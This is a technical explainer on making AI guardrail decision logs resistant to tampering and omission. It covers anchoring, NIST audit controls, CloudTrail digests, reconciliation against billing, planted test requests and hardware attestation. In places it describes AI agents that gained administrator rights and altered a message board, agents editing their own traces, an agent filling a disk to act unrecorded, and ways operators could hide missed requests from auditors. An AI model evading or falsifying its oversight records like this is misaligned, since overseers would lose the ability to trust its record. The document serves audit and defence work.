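Anchoring protects a record only once the root that covers it has left the operator's control. Until then, someone who controls the machine can change the record and compute a new root to match. More frequent anchoring shortens this period but costs more.

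Bindschaedler and colleagues calculated the cost of anchoring 100,000 events at one event per second. They compared Ethereum, a large public blockchain, with a secondary chain that handles transactions more cheaply and settles them on Ethereum:

| Events per batch | Time to fill a batch | Cost on Ethereum | Cost on a secondary chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
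| 1,000 | about 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

The cost estimates combine assumed prices with the computing work measured for each root in 100 transactions on a test network. The secondary chain is 3,000 times cheaper because its assumed price is 3,000 times lower. The real cost will change with fees and exchange rates, but even ten times $2.30 would be trivial for most operators.

A batch takes longer to fill when traffic is low. If the 100,000 requests in the running example arrived evenly over a month, a batch of 100 would take about 45 minutes to fill. An operator can limit how long records go unanchored by also anchoring at fixed times. Anchoring one root a minute would cost about $100 a month on the secondary chain at the study's prices.

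How short the interval between anchors needs to be depends on who might alter the log. An intruder who deletes the traces immediately after breaking in may need only seconds, so a 45-minute interval could be too long. Someone who wants to improve the catch rate first has to find out which allowed requests were harmful. Learning this from user complaints could take days or weeks, so even a daily anchor would expose the deletion. But an operator that runs a better classifier on each request as it arrives could identify likely misses within seconds and remove them before the next anchor.

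In the OpenAI investigation, the investigators could not rule out that agents had altered their message board before OpenAI copied it. If OpenAI had sent a root to an outside witness even every hour, the investigators could have checked whether anyone had changed messages covered by roots from before the agents gained administrator rights.

An operator can also delay an anchor deliberately to gain time for editing. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest that an outsider watch for late roots. If a root arrives every minute for three weeks and then none arrives for two hours, the watcher should ask for an explanation at once, while other records of those two hours still exist. But even if every root arrives on time, the watcher cannot tell from the roots whether a decision never reached the log.

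## Can alteration be prevented, and not only detected?

Hash chains and outside witnesses can reveal that someone has changed a log, but they can't restore the original. If an editor deletes the records of 80 missed requests and a witness's root exposes the deletion, the auditor knows not to trust the measured catch rate of 97.8%, but can't calculate the true rate of 90% without the deleted records. Preventive measures try to preserve the records by taking away the power to change them.

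*Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* is a common reference catalogue from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its control AU-9 covers the protection of audit records, and AU-5 covers what an organisation does when logging fails. NIST updated the catalogue in August 2025 but listed no changes to either control.

AU-9 requires an organisation to protect its audit records and logging tools from "unauthorized access, modification, and deletion", and to alert someone when it detects any of these. The operator normally decides what is authorised, so this wording does little to stop it from ordering a deletion itself. AU-9's optional enhancements are more specific.

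### Who each measure stops

| Measure | NIST control | Whom it stops | Who can get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write-once media | AU-9(1) | Anyone who wants to change a record already written | Whoever chooses what to write, or can replace the medium |
| Copy on a separate system | AU-9(2) | An intruder or AI agent that controls only the guardrail's machine | An administrator of both systems |
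| Append-only permission | Part of AU-9's general access protection | The guardrail software, and anyone who takes it over | Whoever can change the permission |
| Separate administrators | AU-9(4) | An employee who runs the guardrail | Employees acting together, or on the operator's orders |
| Two approvals for a deletion | AU-9(5) | An employee acting alone | Employees acting together, or on the operator's orders |
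| Retention lock | Not listed separately | Anyone without the power to lift it | Whoever can lift it, and anyone with deletion rights once it expires |

Write-once media physically prevent records from being overwritten. NIST counts recordable CDs, DVDs and Blu-ray discs as write-once, but not USB drives or tape cartridges with a write-protection switch, because someone can flip the switch back. Printing the log on paper also works. Schneier and Kelsey mention that Cliff Stoll attached a printer to a networked computer so that an intruder could not erase the log. But a printed log is slow to search. At 50 records a page, the 100,000 records in the running example would fill 2,000 pages. A reader could find record 48,213 by its position, but would have to check every page to find all the scores above 0.60.

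A record is protected only once it reaches the medium. If an operator copies its log to a disc every night, an intruder can edit the day's records until the copy is made. The operator can also make a second disc with different contents and throw the first away. An auditor could detect this only with outside evidence, such as a witnessed root.

If the guardrail sends each record to a separate machine as soon as it writes it, most of the gap before the nightly copy is closed. An intruder who then takes over the guardrail's machine can't take back the records already sent. NIST leaves the frequency of copying to the organisation. If the 100,000 requests arrive evenly over a 30-day month, an hourly copy leaves up to 139 records exposed. In the OpenAI incident, a continuous copy on a machine the agents couldn't reach would have preserved the board messages sent before the agents gained administrator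 rights.

The account that delivers records should have permission only to add them. Agents altered their own traces when Qin and colleagues gave them write access, and an append-only permission is meant to prevent this. The exact permission matters because in some storage systems, an account that can add files can also replace an existing file by writing a new one under the same name.

Separating administrator roles guards against misuse by employees with legitimate access to the system. NIST warns that privileged users who are under audit may interfere with logging or modify the records, so it recommends separating the right to manage the log from other administrator rights. Fujitsu's support staff, who could change branch accounts with little record of what they did, are an example of what can happen without this separation. An organisation can also require two people to approve deletions.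 NIST suggests rotating this duty to make collusion harder, although everyone involved still works for the operator.

A retention lock is a setting that makes a storage service refuse to change or delete a file until a set date. Its strength depends on who can lift it. A lock that an administrator can lift protects against accidents and against intruders who don't have that administrator's password. If nobody at the operator can lift or shorten the lock, it also protects against the operator until that date, although the operator might still be able to close the account or stop paying for it. The lock preserves false records too, so the operator has to correct a mistake by adding a new record. It also makes it harder to remove personal data that should never have been in the log.

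### When the log stops working

Suppose the guardrail allows a request, but the software can't write the decision record because the disk is full or the log server is down. The operator has to decide in advance whether the software should stop the request or let it go ahead unrecorded, since the software has only milliseconds to act.

Under AU-5, an organisation must alert someone within a period it chooses and decide what else to do. NIST's examples of further actions include shutting down the system, overwriting the oldest records and stopping the generation of records. NIST also allows an organisation to do nothing after the alert. An operator could therefore comply with AU-5 and still let every request through unrecorded.

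In the running example, a two-hour outage affects about 278 requests, of which about 275 are harmless. If the operator refuses all requests during the outage, it turns away about 272 harmless ones that the guardrail would have allowed. If it keeps accepting requests, it loses 278 records, of which on average only 0.28 would have shown a missed harmful request. When the outage is accidental, this loss has almost no effect on the measured catch rate.

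Deliberate outages are more serious. If a service keeps handling requests when its log fails, anyone who can break the log can act without leaving a record. For example, an AI agent could fill the disk and then make an unrecorded tool call. Stopping requests when the log fails prevents this, but it lets anyone who can break the log shut down the service. An operator worried about hidden actions should probably accept some risk of shutdown, while a hospital or emergency service might reasonably choose to keep running without a log.

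The choice can also differ by type of action. A support assistant could keep answering questions during an outage but refuse to cancel orders or delete data. This resembles the degraded mode in AU-5(4), which NIST offers as an alternative to a full shutdown. Blocked requests are the easiest case, because the application can return the refusal even when the log is down, losing only the evidence that it did so.

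The software can stop an action whose record failed only if it writes the record first. The guardrail has to send the record, wait for the log server to confirm it, and then release the tool call, which delays every call. If the software writes the record afterwards, a call that deletes a database may already have done so when the write fails. But a record written first can't include the result of the call, so the software has to add a second record afterwards.

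A backup log avoids some of these drawbacks. AU-5(5) allows it to record less than the main log. A guardrail's backup log might hold only the time, the verdict, the policy version and a hash of the request until the main log is working again. The two logs need separate disks and network connections, or the same fault can stop both.

Designers must also decide what happens when the disk is full. If the software overwrites the oldest records, an attacker can erase evidence by flooding the system with new requests. At 512 bytes a record, 10 gigabytes holds about 19.5 million records, which an attacker sending 1,000 requests a second would overwrite in less than six hours. Under AU-5(3), the system can instead reject or delay traffic that exceeds its logging capacity. Open Policy Agent's rate limit drops log records rather than limiting traffic.

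Anchoring raises the same question on a smaller scale. In the system that Bindschaedler and colleagues built, agents keep acting when the blockchain is unavailable. This seems sensible if the system still records the actions locally, although those records stay exposed to alteration for longer.

### What one cloud guardrail records by default

Amazon Bedrock, a service for using AI models through Amazon's cloud business, AWS, includes guardrails. CloudTrail is AWS's general log of activity in a customer's account. According to AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail*, it can record guardrail evaluations, including those made while a model handles a request. The customer has to switch these events on and pay extra for them.

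By default, CloudTrail records ordinary model calls on Bedrock's standard endpoint. AWS's sample entry for such a call includes the caller, the time and the model, but no guardrail verdict. An operator that put the 100,000 requests through Bedrock with these settings would have a record of the calls but not of which ones the guardrail blocked. On a newer endpoint, CloudTrail doesn't record even the model calls by default, according to AWS's *Monitor bedrock-mantle API calls using CloudTrail*.

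| Record | Contents | On by default? | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CloudTrail entry for a model call | Caller, time, model | Yes on the standard connection point, no on the newer one | Recent-event history; also the customer's storage if it sets up a trail |
| CloudTrail entry for a guardrail evaluation | Verdict, filters triggered, guardrail | No | The customer's storage |
| Invocation log | Full request and response | No | The customer's storage or log service |

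A trail is a setting that delivers CloudTrail's records to the customer's storage continuously. Without one, the customer can view only recent events.

The invocation log can help an auditor label the requests or rerun the guardrail on them. AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* states that the log's destination must be in the same account as the logging configuration, and that the logs are stored until someone deletes that configuration. The operator's administrators therefore control both the log and the setting that produces it. The log also omits calls made through the newer endpoint.

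Even when the customer switches on guardrail events, the records may not show which guardrail or version made a decision. AWS lets an organisation enforce a guardrail in addition to one that the application chooses. If both check a request, CloudTrail records both assessments, in no guaranteed order, without identifying which guardrail made each. If only enforced guardrails apply, the version field contains "ENFORCED" instead of a number, and the sample entry's list of guardrails gives their identifiers without versions. An auditor reading the March records could therefore know that an enforced guardrail blocked the fraud request but not which version did.

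AWS recommends using a separate guardrail trace to get the missing details. AWS's *GuardrailConfiguration* shows that the trace is an optional setting on individual requests, so the application's developer has to enable it.

CloudTrail can record several events for one Bedrock call, so counting events can overstate the number of calls. When Bedrock sends an answer piece by piece, CloudTrail records one event for the call and another for the end of the answer. A trail that also records the optional events gets a copy of each, so 100,000 such requests could produce 400,000 events.

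### CloudTrail's signed digests

AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity* describes how CloudTrail can use signed digests to protect the log files it delivers to a customer's storage. CloudTrail computes a hash of each log file and, once an hour, delivers a digest file that lists that hour's log files and their hashes. It signs each digest with a private key that AWS holds, and includes the previous digest's signature to link the digests in a chain.

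The sample digest in AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure* covers one hour and lists one log file. CloudTrail also delivers a digest for an hour without activity, with an empty list. If it delivered digests only for hours with activity, someone could delete an hour's log and its digest and claim that nothing had happened.

An auditor starts with the latest digest and works backwards. AWS's *Custom implementations of CloudTrail log file integrity validation* gives the steps:

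1. Check that the digest came from the storage location written inside it.
2. Fetch AWS's public keys for that period and choose the one that the digest identifies.
3. Combine the digest's end time, location and hash with the previous digest's signature, and check AWS's signature on the result.
4. Hash each log file and compare the result with the hash in the digest.
5. Go to the previous digest and repeat.

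The auditor should fetch the public keys directly from AWS. An operator that supplied the keys could include one of its own and sign false digests with the matching private key. An auditor who copies the files to check them elsewhere also needs to save the latest digest's signature, because AWS stores it separately from the digest's contents.

The digests go into the same storage area as the log files, so an administrator of that area may be able to delete both. The table gives the likely result of several attempts:

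| What the operator does | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|
| Edits a log file | Its hash differs from the one in the digest |
| Deletes a log file | The digest lists a missing file |
| Changes the digest to match | AWS's signature fails |
| Deletes a digest | The next digest refers to a missing one |
| Switches digests off for a week | No digests for that week, then a new chain |
| Switches guardrail events off for a week | Every hash and signature is valid |

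CloudTrail therefore doesn't prevent deletion, and it detects deletion only if somebody validates the log files. AWS points out that switching on log file integrity validation does not validate any files. According to AWS's *Enabling log file integrity validation for CloudTrail*, the feature is on by default for new trails that a customer creates in the web console, but the customer can switch it off. AWS also suggests requiring a second login factor for deletions. This helps against a stolen password, but the operator normally controls the second factor too.

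AWS's validation command checks only the log files that a digest lists. If someone adds a fake log file to the same folder, the command has no hash to compare it with. An auditor should therefore read only the files the digests list.

When a customer restarts logging or turns digests back on, CloudTrail issues a starting digest with no link to any earlier one, so an operator could restart the chain in April, delete everything from March, and present April as the beginning. The remaining files would all pass validation. The auditor would need other evidence that the log existed in March, such as an old digest or an invoice.

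Honest mistakes can also break the chain. If the customer's storage permissions are wrong, digests may not arrive. AWS retries delivery after the customer fixes the problem, but the digests can arrive out of order, so the chain may look broken for a while. An auditor who finds a gap should check the trail's delivery errors and run the validation again before accusing anyone.

An auditor who relies on the digests has to trust AWS, which writes the records, signs the digests, publishes the keys used to check them and runs the storage. AWS could rewrite an old log file and use its private key to sign new versions of all the later digests, and only someone who had kept an original digest would notice. It would have a reason to alter evidence against its own guardrail, though it has little reason to alter logs to improve a customer's catch rate.

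AWS also does not promise a complete record. Its *Amazon Bedrock events* states that AWS services deliver events to CloudTrail on a "best effort basis", so a file with a valid digest may never have contained the decision the auditor is looking for.

### Testing the claim "tamper-proof"

Suppose an operator tells a customer that its guardrail log is tamper-proof because it keeps the log in locked storage. The lock prevents the edit in the running example if the operator can't remove it. By the time an employee learns which 80 harmful requests got through, the records of those requests will already be locked.

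But the operator still owns the storage account and can keep evidence from an auditor without changing a locked record. It can hold back the records of likely misses before they enter the store, or keep two locked logs and show the auditor only one. It can also turn off the logging of guardrail events during a difficult week, or set the lock to expire after 30 days when audits take place once a year.

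A more useful claim would be "After a record enters this store, nobody at our company can change or delete it before 1 April 2027." An auditor can check this against the lock's settings and the list of people who can change them. The claim also makes clear that protection begins only when the record arrives and ends on a set date.

The operator can go further by sending each record to a storage account that the auditor owns, where the operator can add records but not replace or delete them. The operator then cannot lift the lock, shorten it or give the auditor a different copy later. The auditor would have to keep the account running, because an outage could stop the guardrail's service if the operator halts unrecorded actions. The records can contain hashes instead of the requests themselves, so the auditor does not have to hold users' private messages.

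Even in this arrangement, the operator's software decides which records to send, and the auditor can't lock a record that never arrives.

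## How can an evaluator know that every decision was recorded?

Suppose the guardrail allows a harmful request just after the software writes record 48,213, and the software never records that decision. The next decision becomes record 48,214 and includes the hash of record 48,213. No number is missing, every link matches, and outside witnesses will countersign the head. Hash chains and witnesses compare a log with its own earlier states, so they can't detect a decision that was never recorded.

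A count of the records also can't show that every decision was recorded. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes a system that regularly commits to the number of records in a user's session and a hash of them all. This makes later changes to the count detectable, but the count doesn't include decisions that the software never recorded.

*Auditable Agents* defines the action coverage rate as the share of policy-relevant actions that appear in the record. In the running example, after someone removes 80 records, coverage is 99,920 out of 100,000, or 99.92%. An evaluator can count the 99,920 records in the log but needs a source outside it for the total of 100,000.

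### Refuting a claim and supporting it

An operator claims that the fraud guardrail checked every request in March before it reached the model. An auditor can refute this with one authentic record of a request that skipped the check, even if half the other records are lost. But to support the claim, the auditor has to rule out unrecorded exceptions.

Zhao explains the difference with two possible histories. In the first, the guardrail checked every request. In the second, one request bypassed the guardrail and left no record. The operator's log is the same in both, so an auditor who reads only that log has to give the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so the verdict has to be "undecidable". Signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints don't help, because the operator never signed or submitted a record of that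 request. The auditor needs independent records that would have shown the bypass if it had happened.

Zhao proves this assuming that the audited party may omit actions but never invents them, and that independent recorders are always accurate. If the audited party could also invent records, its claim would be no easier to support. The proof sets a minimum requirement, and an independent record that covers only some of the routes to the AI model would still not be enough.

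A claim is also harder to refute when the violation is a failure to do something. In Zhao's invented case, a firm requires a person to approve a permission for each external email with an attachment. The mail gateway records a delivery, but the permissions log has no matching entry. This refutes the firm's claim only if the log is complete for that period. In the case of another email, the firm lost the relevant hour of the log in a storage migration, so Zhao treats the question as undecidable. Similarly, if a reply was delivered without a guardrail record, the request may have gone unchecked, or it may have been checked and the record lost.

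Missing records are less of a problem for claims about rates than for claims about every action. An auditor who knows that exactly 80 records are missing can still calculate a range for the catch rate.

### A hash chain that passed 28 false records

Zhao cites an experiment on agent harnesses from *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026). A harness is the software that runs an AI agent by passing messages between the model and its tools, and it usually also writes the record of the run. The researchers added a hash chain to the record kept by aider, a coding assistant, and made aider falsify that record as it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in the other 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

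This result was predictable, because the harness computes the chain over whatever it writes. The experiment's findings on detection are more useful. Dai and colleagues ran the harness in a sandbox that kept a separate ledger of its traffic with the model, the processes it started and the files it changed. They then compared the harness's record with the ledger. Anything found only in the ledger was an omission, and anything found only in the record was an invention or a change. The comparison found all 28 falsehoods.

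The researchers knew what was false in those runs. In a harder test, they finalized the rules for the comparison before creating 84 new runs with another company's model. The comparison detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered records, though it found genuine gaps in some of them.

Those gaps came from SWE-agent, a widely used harness that accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sent three calls in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply, prompted the model for a single call, and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. It rejected replies for this or one other reason in 19 of its 28 runs. Nobody had tampered with the records, and each one looked complete. A guardrail would leave the same kind of gap if its refusals never reached the log.

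Carefully reading the records was a poor substitute for the ledger. Dai and colleagues had two language models judge whether each record was a faithful account of its run. One flagged 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply as unfaithful, but it also flagged 5 of 13 honest records. The other flagged honest records more often than incomplete ones.

The ledger is complete only if the harness has no other route to the model. For the 84 runs, the researchers blocked every network exit except the one through their recorder, and no outside connection succeeded. An operator could also rewrite the ledger, but the model's supplier had kept its own copies of all 708 calls, and each one matched the ledger exactly.

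An auditor of a guardrail could ask for such copies too, but they would cover only part of the log. If an input guardrail blocks a request before the application calls the model, the supplier never receives it. In the running example, the supplier would have no record of the 1,890 blocked requests. The experiment's tasks also lasted at most seven minutes, and none of its tests involved guardrail decisions.

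### Gateways that every action must pass

An independent record is complete only if every action must pass through a recorder. In *HANSARD*, Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026) propose placing recorders at five points in a multi-agent system: model calls, tool calls, messages between agents, memory writes, and task handoffs between agents. They argue that an agent cannot act without passing through at least one of them.

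*Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes a way to enforce the recording of calls to outside services. A separate component signs each call that needs a credential. The agent can't sign calls itself, so it can't reach the service without going through the component. The component writes a record whether it signs the call or refuses it, which matters for a guardrail log because a refused call leaves no trace at the service. Actions such as editing a local file need no credential, so the agent's own software has to report them, and the record labels them as self-reported.

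A gateway can't record calls that bypass it, such as those made with a developer's test key or by an old version of the application that calls the model directly. Sardianos and colleagues want the operator to sign and publish a list of monitored channels and known unmonitored ones before the system starts running. An investigator can then distinguish evidence the operator never promised to collect from evidence that has disappeared. The list can't include channels that nobody knows about. If the operator runs the gateway, the evaluator also needs a reason to trust the gateway's software, and attestation can partly provide one.

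### Numbering requests before the decision

In an ordinary hash-chained log, the guardrail software assigns a number when it writes a record, so an unwritten record leaves no gap in the numbering. *HANSARD* moves the numbering to a recorder on each channel, which numbers every action as it passes. If the tool channel's recorder issues numbers 711, 712 and 713 but the log has no 712, the gap shows as soon as 713 arrives, and an alarm can alert an investigator immediately.

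Gaps in the numbering cannot reveal that the most recent action went unrecorded, because no later number follows it. A heartbeat, which is a signed signal sent at regular intervals, helps detect when a recorder has stopped altogether. *Agent Authenticator* includes one, so an administrator who switches off the component leaves a detectable interruption in the signal.

A dishonest recorder could let an action through without giving it a number. Sardianos and colleagues keep the recorders' signing keys in protected hardware, but they concede that an organisation cannot, on its own, defeat someone who controls part of its logging system. The best hope is that another organisation's records will contradict the false ones. They present an architecture, not a working system, and don't know whether its overhead would be acceptable at normal traffic levels.

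A simpler proposal applies the same idea to refusals. Kamimura (2026), in *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT*, an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, requires the software to record each attempt before any safety check begins. It must then record exactly one outcome for the attempt, so that:

attempts = denials + generations + errors

With no errors, the running example gives 100,000 = 1,890 + 98,110 + 0. The software has to record each attempt before the guardrail's decision is known. If it later drops an embarrassing outcome, the log will still contain an attempt with no matching outcome.

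But someone who deletes 80 attempts along with their outcomes gets 99,920 = 1,890 + 98,030 + 0, which also balances. Kamimura acknowledges this and says that detecting it requires a commitment to the set of registered records, such as an outside log. As with anchoring, records are protected only once they are registered. The draft suggests registering them within seconds where the need for assurance is highest, and daily for a basic deployment. If the software never records an attempt, the scheme cannot reveal the omission. The draft reports no known implementations by outsiders.

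### Receipts from the service that received the action

When an agent calls an outside service, the service can record the call even if the agent's operator doesn't. In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) proposes that the service sign a receipt for each call. The receipt contains the type of action, the time, the result, and hashes of the input and output. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, then publishes it in a public log. The owner can later search the log for receipts linked to the agent's authorisation token, check the signatures and decrypt the contents.

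Suppose a payment service has issued 12 receipts for an agent's payments, but the tool guardrail's log contains only 11 decisions to allow a payment. The auditor knows that a payment bypassed the guardrail or that a record is missing, and which payment to ask about. The operator can't remove the unmatched receipt or forge a different one without the service's key.

An agent leaves no receipt when it acts outside the services that issue them, or when the guardrail stops a tool call before it reaches the service. Figuera suggests that selected services could send regular heartbeat receipts to show that the channel is working, but has not built this. A service could also conspire with the operator to issue false receipts, though this would be harder to sustain if an action involved several services.

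Adoption is a bigger problem. Figuera reports that no service issues these receipts and admits that services currently have no reason to start. Computing time is not the obstacle, since creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds on a laptop, excluding the time to send it to a public log.

### A complete log can give an incomplete answer

Suppose the public log contains all 20 of an agent's receipts, but the server returns only 10 when the owner searches for them. Each of the 10 has a valid signature and a valid proof that it is in the log, but nothing in them shows that the other 10 exist. An auditor who searches a guardrail log for every block that a supervisor overrode has the same problem.

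An auditor's search may miss receipts because the server is dishonest or because its search index leaves out the relevant field. Figuera says that Rekor, an existing public log, may not support the search that these receipts need. The missing receipts could also be in a different log from the one the auditor is searching.

One remedy is for the server to sign a statement that its answer includes every match up to a given log size. If a missing receipt turns up later, the signed statement is evidence against the server. Alternatively, the auditor can download the whole log and search it locally. Figuera calls this expensive, which is true of a large public log, but the 100,000 records in the running example would take up only about 51 MB, so an auditor of a single guardrail should probably download them all.

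A service can also submit each receipt to several independent logs. If the owner searches all of them, a receipt stays hidden only if every log's operator hides it. This protects against a dishonest operator but not against a submitter that withholds a record, because that record is missing from every log.

### Reconciling 100,000 requests with 99,920 records

Many operators already have a second count of their traffic, in their billing systems or network equipment. Suppose the operator in the running example charges customers for every request, including refused ones, and rents its model from another company that charges for each call. The guardrail always finishes before the application calls the model. After someone deletes the records of 80 missed harmful requests, the auditor finds these totals for March:

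| Source | What it counts | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's billing system | Requests received | 100,000 |
| Guardrail log | Decisions | 99,920 (1,890 blocked, 98,030 allowed) |
| Model supplier's invoice | Calls to the model | 98,110 |

The billing system has 80 more requests than the log has decisions. The supplier's invoice lists 98,110 calls, which implies that 1,890 of the 100,000 requests never reached the model. That matches the number of blocks in the log exactly. The supplier also counted 80 more calls than the log shows as allowed. If the totals are right, all 80 missing records concern requests that the guardrail allowed or never checked. Those requests could be harmless, or they could be the 80 harmful ones whose absence from the log raises the measured catch rate from 90% to 97.8%.

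The totals may differ even when the log is complete. Suppose customers' software resent 80 requests after a timeout, and the guardrail reused its earlier verdicts without writing new records. Billing and the invoice could then both exceed the log by 80 even though every verdict had a record. Different systems may also assign requests that arrive just before midnight on the last day of March to different months. The auditor therefore has to agree on the period and on what counts as a request before comparing the totals.

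Totals can also match when records have been replaced. An editor who knows about the billing count can insert 80 invented records of harmless, allowed requests. The log then has 100,000 records, 98,110 of them allowed, and its totals match both other sources. The auditor can detect this by matching individual requests in both directions, as Dai and colleagues did with their ledger. If the invented records have new request identifiers, 80 billed requests have no log record and 80 log records have no billed request. If the editor reused the old identifiers, the auditor also has to compare the contents, by hashing a network gateway's copy of each original request and checking the result against the input hash in the log. The hashes would differ for the invented records.

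The auditor can use the identifiers of the 80 unmatched requests to find and read those requests in the gateway's copy, as after a spot check, or to ask the affected customers for them.

The auditor should also ask where the billing system gets its numbers. If it counts the records in the guardrail log, it will report the same 99,920 as the log and hide the deletion. Even a separate count may have the same administrator as the log, who could then alter both. The supplier's invoice is better evidence because the supplier wants payment for every call and the operator has a reason to dispute charges for calls it didn't make, though neither is likely to argue over 80 calls in 98,110. Records held by customers or by the services that the tools connect to are also useful, since the operator can't edit them.

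Requests from internal tests and free accounts may never reach the billing system. If such a request also bypasses the guardrail, both records will omit it, so they will agree even though both are incomplete. Zhao accepts that an audit of records cannot rule out requests that bypassed every recorded path.

### Requests planted by the evaluator

An evaluator can avoid this dependence on other people's records by creating some of the events. The evaluator opens ordinary customer accounts, sends requests through them, keeps a private list of those requests, and later checks whether each one has a decision record. This check measures the log's completeness. To measure the guardrail's performance, the evaluator would look at the refusals instead.

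Planted requests are much better at finding selective losses than rare, random ones. If a fault loses 0.08% of records at random, 200 planted requests have only about a 15% chance of including a lost one. But suppose the evaluator plants 200 harmful requests, the guardrail misses about 20 of them, and the operator deletes 80% of the records of missed harmful requests. The chance that all 20 planted records survive by luck is about 1 in 100 trillion.

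That calculation depends on the operator treating planted requests like any others. If the operator finds its guardrail's misses by running a better classifier over old traffic, it will probably find the planted ones too and delete their records. If it relies on user complaints, it will leave the planted records in place unless the evaluator has complained about some of the replies. An operator that recognises the test accounts can also log their requests perfectly and leave gaps elsewhere, so planted requests should resemble normal traffic and come from accounts with some history.

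In *Refusal Transparency*, a separate individual draft, Sabey (2026) proposes a signed report of test attacks against a system that governs AI agents. The report includes the refusal message and full event log for each attack. A fresh value called a seed determines identifiers in the log, so an operator cannot present an old log under a new seed. But the operator chooses the seed and runs the attacks itself against a newly built copy of the system. Sabey notes that the report doesn't establish whether the copy matches the version in use or how the system behaves between test runs.

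To test whether the log is complete, test requests have to go through the same entrance as real users' requests and into the same log. Checking the log that afternoon shows that the software wrote the records, but someone who learns in June that the guardrail missed a request in March may delete the record. Checking the same list of test requests again after several months would catch that.

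## How can an evaluator know that a record was true when written?

Suppose the operator's software skips the fraud guardrail to save time but still writes a false record of a decision: classifier 4.2, policy 17, score 0.12, allow. The hash chain includes the record, a witness countersigns the next root, and the billing count matches because the request has a record. The log is unaltered and complete, so these checks don't reveal that the guardrail never ran.

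An honest operator can also write false records. It might install classifier 4.1 on one server by mistake while the log copies "4.2" from a settings file. A company that rents its model from someone else may not know what it is running. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites tests of companies that all offered the same open model, Kimi K2. On a coarse measure of tool use, some companies' versions were only 61–72% similar to a reference version.

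Signing records does not help an evaluator know whether they were true when written. A signature shows that the software held a certain key, but not what the software was (Sokolov, 2026, *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*). Sokolov compares a signed log to a logbook written by an aircraft's crew, and proposes adding evidence from hardware that the operator cannot rewrite, like a flight recorder sealed by its manufacturer.

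### Measuring a program and running it in isolation

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a computer. The hardware keeps other software on the machine, including the operating system, from reading or changing what runs there. An attestation is a signed statement from the hardware or cloud platform that identifies the program in that area. For a guardrail, the process has six steps:

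1. The operator puts the guardrail inside a program, f, whose source code is public, and loads f into the isolated environment.
2. The platform computes a hash of f as it loads. This hash is the measurement, m.
3. The program receives a request, x, applies the guardrail and produces a response, r.
4. The program computes a commitment, d = Hash(x, r), and asks the platform for an attestation.
5. The platform signs m and d together, using a key that the operator cannot reach.
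6. The evaluator checks the signature, compares m with the measurement they expect for the public code, and compares d with their own hash of x and r.

A valid signature shows that the attestation came from a genuine platform, and a matching measurement shows that f was running. To conclude that the guardrail ran, the evaluator also has to read f's code and confirm that it never attests a response without applying the guardrail.

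### Proof-of-Guardrail

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes this system, which was built for users of AI agents that other people run. An agent's developer claims to use a public guardrail but may skip it, misconfigure it or run a modified version. The developer also wants to keep the agent's design private.

The solution is a wrapper program that contains the guardrail and its configuration. The platform measures the wrapper, which then loads the private agent as a secret input. Inside the isolated environment, the wrapper runs a local server that is the agent's only route to a language model. The agent's inputs, tool calls and outputs pass through this server, where the wrapper applies the guardrail.

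The researchers tested the system with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in Amazon's isolated environments, called Nitro Enclaves. They simulated three kinds of tampering:

| What the researchers changed | Check that failed | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| One line of the guardrail's code | Measurement | 10 of 10 |
| One random byte of the attestation | Platform's signature | 100 of 100 |
| The response shown to the user | Commitment | 100 of 100 |

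Hashes and signatures should catch all of these changes, so the results mainly show that the implementation works. The researchers did not test an agent that attacks the wrapper from inside. Because the agent loads after the measurement, it could bypass the guardrail if the wrapper let it run arbitrary commands. Jin and colleagues suggest accepting only prompts, not executable code, from the developer.

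Guardrail checks and responses took 25% to 38% longer in the isolated environment. A content check took 547 milliseconds instead of 421, and a fact check took 20.4 seconds instead of 16.0. Individual times varied a lot, so these percentages are rough. Creating an attestation took another 98 milliseconds, and verifying one took 5.

The machine cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the price of the small ordinary server used for comparison. Over a 30-day month, that is about $138 instead of $7.50. Most of the difference comes from the larger machine needed to hold the whole guardrail runtime in the environment's memory. An operator that already rents larger machines would pay much less extra.

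The content guardrail used Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. The wrapper called it through an outside service, which ran outside the isolated environment. The attestation therefore covers the code that requested the verdict and acted on it, but not the model. The evaluator has to trust that the service ran Llama Guard 3 and not some other model.

The researchers also built a demonstration on the messaging service Telegram, where the commitment covered only the response. If the agent answered "No" to one question, the attestation for that response would also fit any other question answered "No". In a decision log, the commitment should also include the request, or an operator could attach a genuine attestation to the wrong record.

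### A valid proof for a missed request

In tests by Jin and colleagues, the content guardrail caught 54% of unsafe cases (a recall of 0.54). At that rate, it would miss 460 of the 1,000 harmful requests in the running example, and all 460 could have valid attestations. Only 59% of the cases it flagged as unsafe were unsafe. A malicious developer can also study a public guardrail to find ways to evade it. Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise the system as proof of safety.

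An auditor can still use the narrower result. In the running example, attestations would let the auditor attribute the 90% catch rate to classifier 4.2 under policy 17, though the rate would not change.

The measurement must cover the policy as well as the classifier. If the program reads its threshold from a settings file after it loads, someone can change the threshold from 0.80 to 0.95 without changing the measurement. Including the policy in the measured program solves this, but the operator then has to publish a new measurement whenever it changes the policy.

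### From one response to a month of records

An attestation for one response cannot show that fraud policy 17 applied to every request in March. The operator could instead store one in every decision record. The sample attestation from Jin and colleagues is about 6,500 characters long, so 100,000 of them would take up about 650 MB, compared with 51 MB for the records themselves. Creating them would take 2.7 hours of computing time, and verifying them would take about eight and a half minutes.

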